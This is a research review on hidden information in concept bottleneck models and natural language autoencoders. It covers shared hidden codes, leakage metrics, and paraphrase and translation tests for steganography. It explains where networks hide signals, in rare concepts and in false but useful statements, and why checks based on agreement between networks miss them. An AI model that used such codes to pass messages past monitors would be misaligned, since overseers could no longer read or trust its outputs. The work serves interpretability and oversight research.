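The joint models' advantage of 30 percentage points is hard to explain without hidden information, since both kinds of model had to identify the bird from the same 109 concepts. Finer shades of meaning can't explain it, because the sequential models' concept values could express these too. The last column also suggests hidden information. When given human labels instead of predicted values, the sequential models lost about 10 points and the joint models about 55. Some loss is normal for a classifier that learned from predicted values, because labels are distributed differently. But the joint models lost so much that they must have depended heavily on something in the predicted values that the labels lacked.

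Cunningham thought accuracy with substituted labels was a reasonable indicator of whether a model uses concepts as people do, though he wanted a better one. One difficulty is that the independent models did best with human labels but were useless with their own predictions, because they had fitted their training pictures so closely.

Saralajew and colleagues obtained similar results with different networks. Their joint model reached 58 percent accuracy when trained on the labels of individual pictures, well above the 37.5 percent that the labels alone supported. In a separate experiment with majority labels, they used networks that processed only a small patch of the picture at a time. Adding the class error to the training raised the species accuracy obtainable from the concept values from 43 to 55 percent, but lowered concept accuracy from 90 to 71 percent.

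### Reading another network's concepts

Cunningham planned to use two joint models, A and B, to clean up each other's concepts. He would train them separately, then swap their concept values half of the time, so that each model's classifier received the values produced by the other. He expected the hidden information to consist of unnatural additions that differed between the models. Neither classifier would then be able to use the other model's additions, and accuracy would fall sharply as soon as the swapping began.

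Instead, the change barely showed in the training curves. He first suspected a mistake in his code. To investigate, he began recording what he called cross accuracy during the earlier phase, when the models were still training separately. If g_A and f_A are the two parts of model A, and g_B and f_B those of model B, then

accuracy of A = share of pictures for which f_A(g_A(x)) is the right species,

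cross accuracy = share of pictures for which f_B(g_A(x)) is the right species.

Suppose model A signals a woodpecker by slightly raising its value for "spotted wings", and model B signals one by slightly lowering its value for "green crown". The classifier f_B has learned to detect the change in the crown value, so it misses A's signal. It can use only the ordinary content of A's concepts, so cross accuracy should be no better than the roughly 40 percent of a sequential model. If both models use the same signal, cross accuracy should be close to 70 percent.

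The cross accuracies showed that the two models learned the same things in the same ways and at the same speed. This was expected for the concepts, but it was also true of the additional information that made the joint models more accurate. Neither model had received any output from the other, so they had developed the same code independently.

### Rare concepts and plausible falsehoods

This may be partly because some concepts are better hiding places than others. Cunningham guessed that the extra information would go into concepts with low entropy, because they have unused capacity. A concept that is true of only 2 percent of the pictures uses about 0.14 bits of its one-bit capacity. The question about the vault's back door also uses little of its capacity.

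To test the guess, he compared the joint models' concept values with those of a sequential model, which had no incentive to add anything. The two differed most on low-entropy concepts. This is stronger evidence than it may seem, because rare concepts should be easier to predict, which alone would make the models' values more alike. The tendency was stronger when training gave the concept labels more weight, but it varied a good deal between models. One result was so odd that he looked for an error, but he found none.

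With the random strings, there was no such clue about where to hide the extra digits, because every position in the code was equally good. Among the bird concepts, the rarely used ones stand out, and they are the same for every network trained on the same labels. They can therefore serve as a Schelling point, like a red lever among otherwise identical levers.

Cunningham also gave the concept values from joint models to the classifier of a sequential model, which had never trained on them. The classifier named the training pictures more accurately with these values than with the ones it had learned from. The joint models' values must therefore have contained extra information that an outside classifier could already use, which suggests that some of the hidden information did not need a special code. Cunningham concluded that the joint models had changed when a concept is switched on, as well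 as how a classifier interprets it.

For example, suppose the sequential classifier has learned that a red crown suggests a certain woodpecker, and in one photograph a branch hides the bird's head. A sequential model might give "red crown" a value of 0.3 because the crown isn't visible. A joint model could recognise the woodpecker from the pattern on its back and give the concept a value of 0.9. Any classifier that associates red crowns with this woodpecker will then do better, but a person who reads the concepts will believe that the photograph shows a red crown.

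Such a message is false in its ordinary sense, yet it leads to the right species. Rounding or rewording the message wouldn't reliably remove the information, because it is in the statement itself. Separate networks can also easily discover this trick, because they all learn the same associations between features and species. But the trick can't be the whole explanation, because if the joint models had done nothing else, their own classifiers should have scored much better than 15 percent when given human labels.

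### What made the codes differ

Cunningham then varied the training to find out what the shared code depended on. One change was dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that a network can't rely too much on any of them. He applied it to half of the units in the layer just before the concept predictors. When only one of the two models had dropout, cross accuracy was clearly lower than the models' own accuracy but still far above a sequential model's, so the models still shared most of their code.

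Dropout also consistently improved the joint models' accuracy with human labels. Cunningham wrote that this surprised him because he had expected a classifier trained without dropout to be more sensitive to small variations in the concept values, and so to do worse with labels unlike anything it had received in training. His surprise is hard to follow, because that reasoning implies that dropout would help.

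The weight on the concept labels, λ, mattered more. Models trained with very different values of λ hid information in very different ways, and their cross accuracies were low. Cross accuracy fell quite smoothly as the difference in λ grew, which suggests that there is a continuous range of codes and that the weight determines which one a model learns. The codes showed some signs of a sudden change between weights of 0.5 and 1, and were fairly stable between 2 and 5. For any set of concept values, the best classifier was always the one that had trained with them.

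In a basic test, Cunningham also trained two models whose main Inception-v3 networks began with random weights instead of the pretrained ones, and these models did not share hidden information in the same way. Pretraining therefore seems to be a large part of why the codes were alike. But the models without it were also far less accurate than the usual 70 percent, and their concepts seemed less robust, so networks that had learned enough about birds from scratch might still have arrived at a common code.

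### Why training across pairs did not help

Different weights produced different codes, so Cunningham could still try his original plan with models whose codes differed. He trained classifiers on concept values drawn at random from two models, with weights as far apart as 0.1 and 10. If the two codes conflicted, the classifier might learn to ignore both and rely on the ordinary meaning of the concepts. It would then do better with human labels than a normal joint model of the same accuracy.

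None of the pairs achieved this. In ordinary joint models, a higher λ lowers accuracy with predicted concepts but raises accuracy with human labels. The paired models fell exactly along the same trade-off line. Pairing the models had neither removed useful hidden information nor brought the concepts closer to their human meaning.

Cunningham suspected that the classifier could tell which model had produced the values it received. He trained a small two-layer network to do only that, with these results on pictures held back from training:

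| Weight on concept labels, model A | Weight on concept labels, model B | Dropout in both | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | yes | 97.9% |
| 0.5 | 2 | no | 86.0% |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 98.1% |
| 1 | 1 | no | 82.3% |

Guessing would identify the source correctly half the time. A classifier that can identify the source can learn each model's convention separately, so it doesn't need to find one reading that suits both. The image autoencoders of Tieleman and colleagues had similarly "signed" their codes.

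Two models with the same settings can share a code and still be easy to tell apart, just as two people can write the same language in different handwriting. Cross accuracy measures whether a classifier can use another model's values, while the small network could pick up any consistent difference between the two models' values, including differences unrelated to the species.

The string experiments had avoided the problem of signatures by freezing the decoders and training a new encoder for all of them. Cunningham doubted that this would work as well here. A sequential classifier already did better with the joint models' values without further training, so a new encoder could probably learn to produce similar values for a frozen classifier. A false value for the crown can help a classifier find the right species because a bird's crown is correlated with its species, whereas a false value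 for an agreed digit in a random string gave the decoder no information about a hidden one.

### Agreement as evidence of ordinary meaning

These results are a serious problem for methods that treat agreement between networks as a sign of ordinary meaning. Such a method keeps what the networks have in common and discards the rest, so with two of Cunningham's similar bird models it would keep most of the hidden information and treat it as something a person can understand. His proposal to score a note by how likely two networks would be to write it has the same problem, because a misleading phrase would score well if both networks would use it in the same situation.

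Cunningham drew a similar lesson for language models that write out their reasoning. He thought that if they hide information, models that share a pretrained network probably have natural ways to do it, which rules out some remedies he had hoped to use. In this respect, two note-taking agents built from the same language model would resemble the bird classifiers more than the string autoencoders.

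One advantage of a common code is that researchers may be able to study it once and recognise it elsewhere. If extra information tends to go into rare concepts, they know where to look first. A main aim of Cunningham's future work was to understand in more detail where the information goes.

He was also somewhat encouraged by how easily the small network identified the source, because this suggested that hiding information noticeably changes the concept values. The evidence for this is thin. Both models in each pair were joint models, whose training gives them an incentive to hide information, so the test didn't show that the network could tell a model that hides information from one that doesn't. Some of the differences it detected may have been harmless effects of the random starting weights. A more informative test would compare joint models with sequential ones and check whether the network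 also works on models it wasn't trained on. Using the network's output as a training penalty would also be risky, since two models could become indistinguishable by adopting the same hidden code.

It is uncertain how far the finding extends beyond these birds. Cunningham called it "just one datapoint" and presented the work as unfinished. The work covers one set of photographs and one main network. He also stopped training after a fixed 150 passes through the data, which may have been too few for models with a high weight on the concept labels.

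The most important limit is that the classifiers shared a pretrained network. Research on subliminal learning gives some idea of how much a common origin can matter. In one set of experiments in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, student models learned from number sequences written by a teacher model with a favourite animal. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 percent of the students favoured the animal more than any student in a comparison group did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their training text in a different order, only 19 percent did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. But when students learned directly from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. So a common origin can make hidden signals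 much easier to share, but it is not necessary. Cunningham planned to repeat his bird-classifier tests with ResNets, another family of pretrained image networks, to see whether models with different main networks would also hide information alike.

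## Measuring and reducing leakage in concept bottleneck models

Concept values can carry extra information even when training gives the network no reason to add any. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained one network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those scores. The data contained no fours or fives, so the true concept labels were useless for this task, yet the second network was right 69 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

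The first network's training had nothing to do with odd and even numbers. But its scores were continuous, so digits with different shapes got slightly different scores, which the second network could use. Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to measure this leakage and limit it during training, mostly with a quantity called mutual information.

### How much one concept reveals about another

The mutual information between A and B is the amount by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A:

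I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B),

where H(A) is the entropy of A, and H(A|B) is the entropy that remains, on average, once B is known. Consider two concepts in a set of 100 birds:

| | Black crown | Other crown |
|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 40 | 10 |
| Other wings | 10 | 40 |

Half the birds have a black crown, so the crown's entropy is 1 bit. Someone who knows the wing colour can guess the crown correctly 80 percent of the time, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information between the two concepts is therefore 0.28 bits. It would be zero if they were unrelated, and 1 bit if wing colour always revealed the crown colour.

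Now suppose a network gives "black wings" a value of 0.9 when the crown is also black and 0.8 when it is not. For birds without black wings, it gives 0.2 and 0.1 in the same two cases. Rounding these values gives the right answer for every bird, so the network's concept accuracy is perfect. But the exact value also reveals whether the crown is black, which raises the mutual information between the wing value and the crown to 1 bit, of which the additional 0.72 bits are leakage.

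### Two leakage scores

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, base two scores on this comparison between predicted concepts and true ones. Let cᵢ be the true label for concept i, ĉᵢ the value that the network predicts, and y the class. The concepts-task leakage score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y)).

The leakage score measures how much more information the predicted concept gives about the class than the true concept label does, as a fraction of the class entropy H(y). With 200 equally common species, H(y) is 7.64 bits. If half the species have black wings, the true label for that concept gives 1 bit about the species. If a network's prediction for the concept takes four different values, each for a quarter of the species, it gives 2 bits, so the score is (2 − 1)/7.64, or 0.13.

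The interconcept leakage score does the same for pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

If the network in the example reports the crown as a plain 0 or 1, the first term is 0.76 and the second is 0.28, so the score is 0.48. Parisini and colleagues average each score over all the concepts. When a predicted concept reveals less than its label, they count this as poor learning and set the score to zero.

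Ordinary accuracy can miss severe leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of coloured shapes, with different weights on the concept labels. Both models predicted every concept and class correctly. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as a classifier trained on true concepts, while the other did 67 percentage points worse.

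They call this shortfall the intervention score and use it to test their leakage scores. Across dozens of models for each dataset, they calculated how closely each leakage score tracked the shortfall, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect. They also tested an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, which trains small networks to predict each concept from the values of the others. These are four of the eight results:

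| Dataset | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Oracle Impurity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table of numbers | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Coloured shapes | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| CUB bird photographs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The new scores are better than the old one on real photographs, but they are not precise predictors. A correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variation between the bird models, and 0.49 for about a quarter of the variation between the skin models. The models also differed in how much weight training gave the concept labels, which affects both leakage and the response to corrections, so the correlations may be lower among models trained in the same way.

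The shortfall is itself an imperfect standard, because a model can leak and still improve when people correct its concepts. A model that gets worse has certainly leaked. Parisini and colleagues show the problem with concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number. When someone corrects a concept, the model uses either its list for "present" or its list for "absent", and both lists can contain information about the species. These models can respond well to corrections despite severe leakage. In earlier work on CUB, the accuracy of concept embedding models barely changed when researchers removed up to 90 percent of the concepts.

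The scores compare a model with human labels instead of another model, so they avoid the problem in *Universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*, where separately trained classifiers hid information in similar ways. But any mistakes in the labels carry over to the scores. Parisini and colleagues used the majority-vote labels for CUB, so a network that recognised the species first and then looked up that species' concepts would match the labels exactly and have leakage scores of zero.

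### Why more concept training is not enough

Giving the concept labels more weight reduces leakage, but Parisini and colleagues found that leakage levels off above zero. Beyond a certain weight, some models stopped learning the task reliably, and in others leakage rose again. More expressive codes also leaked more. For yes-or-no concepts, unbounded values held more hidden information than probabilities.

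Missing concepts also caused leakage. Parisini and colleagues removed some of the labelled concepts and found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. With all 112 CUB concepts, a classifier trained on the true labels named every species correctly. With 22 concepts, it reached 84 percent, so a jointly trained model could improve its accuracy by passing the missing information through the remaining concepts. A classifier too simple for the task also caused leakage, because the concept network then did part of the classification and encoded the result in the concept values.

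Mahinpei and colleagues had already shown how far a model can compensate for a missing concept. They trained models to predict whether at least two of three independent concepts were true, but labelled only the first two. A classifier given the correct labels for those two concepts scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A jointly trained model with only two concept values scored 0.999. Adding a third, unlabelled value did not solve the problem, because the model did not consistently encode the missing concept there. In another test, making the concept values uncorrelated did not stop leakage either, since uncorrelated values can still depend on each other in more complicated ways.

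### Predicting a concept and encoding nothing else

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that the usual training objective doesn't create a bottleneck. A concept loss trains a unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but it doesn't limit what else the unit contains.

For a unit with value zⱼ, a concept cⱼ and an input x, the total information can be split in two:

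I(zⱼ;x) = I(zⱼ;cⱼ) + I(zⱼ;x|cⱼ).

The first part is information about the concept. The second is whatever else the unit reveals about the picture once the concept is known. In the black-wings example, the unit's four values carry 1.72 bits in total, 1 bit about the wings and 0.72 about the crown. The concept loss rewards the first part but is unaffected by the second.

The proposed remedy, called a Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, adds a penalty on the second part. The unit's value includes some random noise, so each picture produces a distribution of values, p(zⱼ|x). Training also learns one distribution for each value of the concept, q(zⱼ|cⱼ), and reduces

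average of KL(p(zⱼ|x) ‖ q(zⱼ|cⱼ)),

where KL measures how far the first distribution is from the second. The penalty is zero if all pictures with the same label produce the same distribution. In the simplest case, both distributions are bell curves with a fixed spread σ. If μⱼ(x) is the centre for the picture and mⱼ(cⱼ) the centre for its label, the penalty for each picture is

(μⱼ(x) − mⱼ(cⱼ))² / 2σ².

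This closely resembles the representation loss in Cunningham's experiments with binary strings. The encoder could almost avoid that loss by shrinking its hidden signal, but noise makes shrinking much less useful because a smaller signal is harder to decode. If σ is 0.1 and two hidden messages differ by 0.1, a decoder can tell them apart 69 percent of the time. If they differ by only 0.01, it succeeds 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

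The constraint also gives corrections a clearer meaning. When a person changes "black wings" from no to yes, the unit should contain no other information for the correction to erase. However, a strictly minimal model cannot use information that has no labelled concept. With the 22 CUB concepts, even perfect concept predictions would give it only about the 84 percent accuracy that Parisini and colleagues obtained from true labels, while an ordinary joint model can recover some of the missing accuracy through leakage.

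### Limiting everything the concepts reveal about the input

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, use a broader penalty. If X is the picture, Z the network's internal representation, C the concepts and Y the class, they aim to maximise

I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β I(X;C),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The first two terms reward concepts that the network can predict and that help identify the class. The last penalises all information about the picture, including legitimate information about the concepts. The hope is that useful information will be worth its cost and the rest will disappear.

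They tested two versions. One replaces the mutual information with a bound that is easier to calculate, and the other estimates it directly. Some of the class accuracies, in percent, were:

| Pictures and model | No penalty | Bound | Direct estimate | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds, joint training | 70.8 | 72.7 | 72.6 | 91.9 |
| CUB birds, independent training with yes-or-no concepts | 64.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 91.9 |
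| AwA2 animals, joint training | 87.6 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 89.3 |
| AwA2 animals, concepts predicted one after another | 88.4 | 87.6 | 87.9 | 89.3 |
| aPY everyday objects, joint training | 79.7 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 86.6 |

The penalty improved every model on the birds and made little difference on the animals, where a few models got slightly worse. Concept accuracy mostly changed by about a percentage point or less. So the penalty usually did not reduce accuracy, although the bird models remained much less accurate than a network that did not have to use concepts.

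The evidence that the penalty reduced leakage is less convincing. The joint bird model's Oracle Impurity Score fell from 4.7 to 2.0, but Parisini and colleagues had found that this score is well above zero even for independently trained models with yes-or-no concepts, which they consider free of leakage by construction. Galliamov and colleagues' independent yes-or-no model also scored 3.8 without the penalty, which would make it leakier than a joint model with the penalty.

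A simple reduction in the mutual information I(X;C) cannot explain the improvement, because in some cases the ordinary models retained less information about the input than the penalised ones. Galliamov and colleagues suggest, perhaps correctly, that the ordinary models had compressed too much and discarded useful features, whereas the penalty made compression more selective. They also tried six values of β, but the results were inconclusive, and they settled on 0.5.

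The results with corrected concepts provide better support. Averaged over different numbers of corrected concept groups, the joint bird model's accuracy rose from 54 percent without the penalty to 66 and 65 percent with the two versions. But all three averages are below the accuracies in the table, which were measured without corrections. This is hard to reconcile with Galliamov and colleagues' report that their penalised models improve steadily as concepts are corrected.

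### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is in practice, because a model without leakage must ignore useful information. The paper proposes "benign" leakage, which supplies the missing information but keeps each named concept in a known place so that people can still correct it.

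He tested this on CUB with 22 labelled concepts and 500 additional units that had no assigned meaning. Besides the usual losses, training penalised classification errors made when the true concepts replaced the predicted ones. The model identified 73.3 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained model without the extra units. It predicted the concepts almost as well as that model, and its accuracy rose when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected its concept predictions.

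It also seemed to use the named concepts in an ordinary way. For each species, he compared the five units with the most weight in the two models' classifiers. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two independent models with different random starting points. Without the extra penalty, only 2.0 were the same.

This is good evidence that corrections can be useful despite leakage, but weaker evidence that a person can understand the decision, because the 26-point gain in accuracy relies on information in units that nobody has labelled. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that researchers can't test claims about lost interpretability unless they define interpretability.

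Parisini and colleagues describe a more concrete risk, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. If the model encodes the spread in its value for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade may unknowingly erase that information. They conclude that if the labelled concepts are insufficient and nobody can add more, the task is unsuitable for a concept-based model. Storing the extra information in separate units, as Cunningham hoped to do with his free bits, would avoid erasing it, but the doctor still could not read it.

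### Fixed concepts and free text

Most of these methods need a fixed list of labelled concepts. The leakage scores compare each prediction with its label, the minimality constraint uses a label to define the permitted distribution, and Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty substitutes true values. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that concepts chosen in advance may also not predict the class well or may be impossible to learn from the data. They find that models built on such concepts often do much worse than unrestricted networks once researchers control for leakage.

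Some recent systems avoid hand labelling by having a language model propose the concepts and an image-and-text model score each picture on them. Parisini and colleagues expect these systems to leak much as other models do when their classifiers learn from graded scores. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) describe a "linearity problem" that lets some recent models bypass the concepts entirely. This can happen when the concept scores and the classifier are both linear. If the scores are Ax, where x is a list of image features, and the classifier computes W(Ax), the two steps amount to a single linear classifier, (WA)x. With enough different concepts, training can choose W to produce any linear classifier of x, whatever the concepts' names mean.

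The penalty on I(X;C) is the easiest to apply to text because the term itself needs no concept labels. If the encoder always writes the same text for the same state, the mutual information between state and text equals the entropy of the text. The penalty is then the one Krakovna, Varma and Kumar suggested for ELK, and it does not favour a true story over a false one with the same entropy.

A minimality constraint for text would have to limit I(T;X|M), the information that the text T carries about the state X beyond M, what the text means to a person. This would penalise messages hidden in the choice of synonyms. But M comes from the text, whereas a concept label comes from someone who looked at the bird. If the text falsely says "the guard is on patrol" as a code for something else, that statement is part of M, so the constraint doesn't penalise it. Researchers would need to know where the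 guard really was to penalise it.

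## Natural language autoencoders and the tests for hidden messages

Ordinary text can express far more than a fixed list of concepts, so it can describe a network's state more fully, but it also gives an encoder more ways to hide information. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic presented the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes a language model's activations in a short passage and then rebuilds them from the passage alone. Nobody has to choose the concepts or label any examples. The encoder and decoder train together, as CycleGAN's translators did, so the researchers also tested whether the descriptions contained hidden messages.

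### From an activation to a paragraph and back

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a series of layers. An NLA describes the model's activations for one token at one layer, which form a list of numbers called h. For Anthropic's Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They scaled every h to the same magnitude before using it.

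Anthropic describes the system as three copies of one language model. The target model stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second copy, the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector (a list of numbers). The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace the numbers that normally represent it with a scaled version of h. The verbalizer then writes a description, z, in four or five short snippets.

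The third copy, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned final step turns its activations at the last token into a guess at h. Training reduces the reconstruction loss

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess.

In one example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. From the activations at the end of that line, the verbalizer described a humorous poem that would probably end with "rabbit", and Claude did end the couplet that way. But the description also included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

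The target model never uses these descriptions, and training an NLA doesn't change the target's activations. Cunningham's note-taking agent, by contrast, would have had to work from its own notes during training, which could have changed how it represented the world.

### What the reconstruction score means

To compare NLAs for different models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

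FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

Suppose there are only two possible activations, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and they are equally common. Their average is (0.8, 0.4). Guessing it every time gives a squared error of 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. Now suppose the reconstructor guesses (0.9, 0.2) for the first activation and (0.7, 0.6) for the second. The squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 in both cases, so

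FVE = 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 0.75.

Each guess is only halfway between the average and the right answer, even though the score sounds close to perfect. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated ended with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, so their typical error was still about 45 to 63 percent of what it would be if they always guessed the average. A large part of the state is lost when it passes through the text.

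### Regression for one half, reinforcement learning for the other

The reconstructor is the easier half to train. Its guess changes smoothly with its weights, so the researchers can calculate which small adjustment to the weights would bring the guess closer to h. This is ordinary regression, with the description as the input and h as the target.

That calculation doesn't work for the verbalizer, because it outputs separate words. A small change in its weights makes some words slightly more likely, but it doesn't turn one word gradually into another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train it by reinforcement learning. In their NLAs for openly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same h, and each description z gets a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖². If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04, the average is 0.07, so training makes the last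 two more likely and the first two less likely.

Each training step uses a fixed reconstructor to score the verbalizer's text, but both models change after every step. Together they can turn an accidental habit into a private convention, as CycleGAN's translators did. For example, the verbalizer might come to write "monarch" instead of "king" whenever a sentence is about to end. Cunningham froze his decoders to prevent this. An NLA lacks that protection, and its loss doesn't require the text to make sense.

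Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much training. Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce about five million tokens of text. Anthropic also trained an NLA for Llama-3.3-70B, and anyone can try it and the Gemma one on the website Neuronpedia.

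### What keeps the text readable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried plain copies of the target model for both halves. The verbalizer had never received activations from a later layer in place of a token, and it wrote nonsense. In some of these early runs, the text became garbled while FVE, the only measure that training used, rose. The two halves were communicating better by that measure, but in a code that no person could read.

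To prevent this, they added a warm start, a round of ordinary training on readable examples. They cut passages at random points and computed h for the last token of each. Then they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. One passage described the arrest of Korean officials in 1519 and broke off in the middle of "Joseon", the name of a dynasty. Claude's list included the unfinished name, the formal style of a historical chronicle and the cabinet meeting the text was about to describe. The verbalizer learned to write such lists from h, and the reconstructor learned to predict h from them. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before any reinforcement learning.

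Claude's lists serve much the same purpose as the preferred representation in Cunningham's agenda, because they establish how the code uses language before the pressure to pass on more information begins. But the lists are guesses, because Claude had only the text and had to imagine what a model reading it would be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. It may also encourage the verbalizer to make things up. The lists often quote the text, but a single activation probably doesn't preserve every earlier word, so the verbalizer learns to write exact quotations without always having the information to get them right.

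Cunningham kept his representation loss throughout training, but the lists play no part in an NLA's reinforcement learning. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty takes over instead. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain that it compares the verbalizer's probabilities for each next token with the ones it had after the warm start. In simplified form, the verbalizer is trained to increase

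−‖h − AR(z)‖² − β × KL(AV ‖ AV₀),

where AV is the current verbalizer, AV₀ is the warm-started one and β sets the strength of the penalty. In their own NLAs, Bazzani and Mossing set β to 0.01.

The KL penalty grows with the amount of information a code carries. Suppose that for some activation from a text about Korean history, the warm-started verbalizer would name any of eight kings with equal probability. If training leads it to name the same king every time, the choice of king can carry 3 bits, and the KL divergence is ln 8, or about 2.1. Signalling through 20 choices between two equally likely synonyms would give a divergence of 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9. But the penalty for naming one king is the same whether he is the right one, the wrong one or a symbol for something unrelated.

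Other researchers arrived at similar designs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt independently wrote a proposal in 2023 for an NLA-like architecture called a Consistency Lens. Roger later advised the Anthropic project. While preparing their paper, the Anthropic researchers also learned of Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, which Sviatoslav Chalnev had developed independently. This method trains a similar pair of models by reinforcement learning, with a warm start and a KL penalty, and its name refers to the round-trip check that CycleGAN also used. The methods differ mainly in their warm starts. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, explain that Chalnev's verbalizer first learned to answer questions about activations and to predict the surrounding tokens, whereas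 Anthropic's learned from written descriptions.

### Paraphrase, shuffling and French

To look for hidden messages, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote finished descriptions in several ways and gave the new versions to the reconstructor. If FVE fell sharply even though the meaning had stayed the same, the reconstructor must have been relying on something other than the meaning.

| Change to the description | What the change removes | Effect on FVE |
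|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Original wording | Small drop |
| Shuffling the bullet points | Original order | Small drop |
| Translation into French | English wording and grammar | Small drop |
| Rewriting for coherence | Contradictory claims | Large drop |
| Summary in two or three sentences | Much of the detail | Large drop |

The first three results are good evidence against a code based on word order or the choice of synonyms. Translation into French is probably the hardest of these tests to pass, because if the verbalizer used "monarch" and "king" as signals, a translator might well write "roi" for both and erase the difference. The gap between original and rewritten descriptions also didn't widen during training.

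CycleGAN's hidden signal, by contrast, failed when researchers added noise too faint to see. One likely reason for the difference is that an NLA's reconstructor begins as a copy of a language model, which already associates a sentence with its paraphrase and French translation, so it can easily use the description's meaning from the start. CycleGAN's second translator had to learn to interpret maps during the same training that rewarded hiding a signal in them.

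Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of steganography in their NLAs, but they think enough further training would probably produce it. They don't regard the last two rows as clear evidence of a code, because those changes delete information. This is clearly right for the summaries, but the coherence test is harder to interpret, because at least one of two contradictory claims must be false. If deleting contradictions lowers FVE, some of the information the reconstructor uses may be in false statements. The gap for these two changes may also have grown late in training.

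Paraphrasing is also a poor test for descriptions that bypass the human reader by quoting the original text. The reconstructor contains copies of the layers that produced h, so it can partly recompute h if it receives the right words. Suppose the target model is reading a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and its activations represent Texas. A description that only repeats the question could lead the reconstructor to represent Texas as well, without telling a person anything about what the model had worked out.

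Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limited copying by keeping descriptions under 500 tokens and using longer texts, so that a description couldn't copy the whole text. They still found some copied sentences. Bazzani and Mossing found much more copying in an NLA that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens. On average, its descriptions contained a run of 11.2 tokens copied from the text, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA. They also trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, while the NLA reached about 0.8. Copying the end of the text could therefore achieve most of the NLA's score, although they found no sign in their other tests that copying was yet a major problem.

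### Reliable themes and invented details

An NLA also confabulates, meaning it presents false statements as fact. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text, such as an article about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split each description into separate claims and checked them against the text.

Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or exact quotations. Even the false claims were usually related to the subject. For example, the verbalizer wrongly described the article as mentioning "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real collection of Korean royal records. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore recommend reading NLA descriptions for themes and trusting a specific claim more when it recurs.

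They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim did the most harm, followed by a false claim related to the text, then an unrelated false claim. These differences were noisy, so the reconstruction error can't be used reliably to tell whether a particular claim is true.

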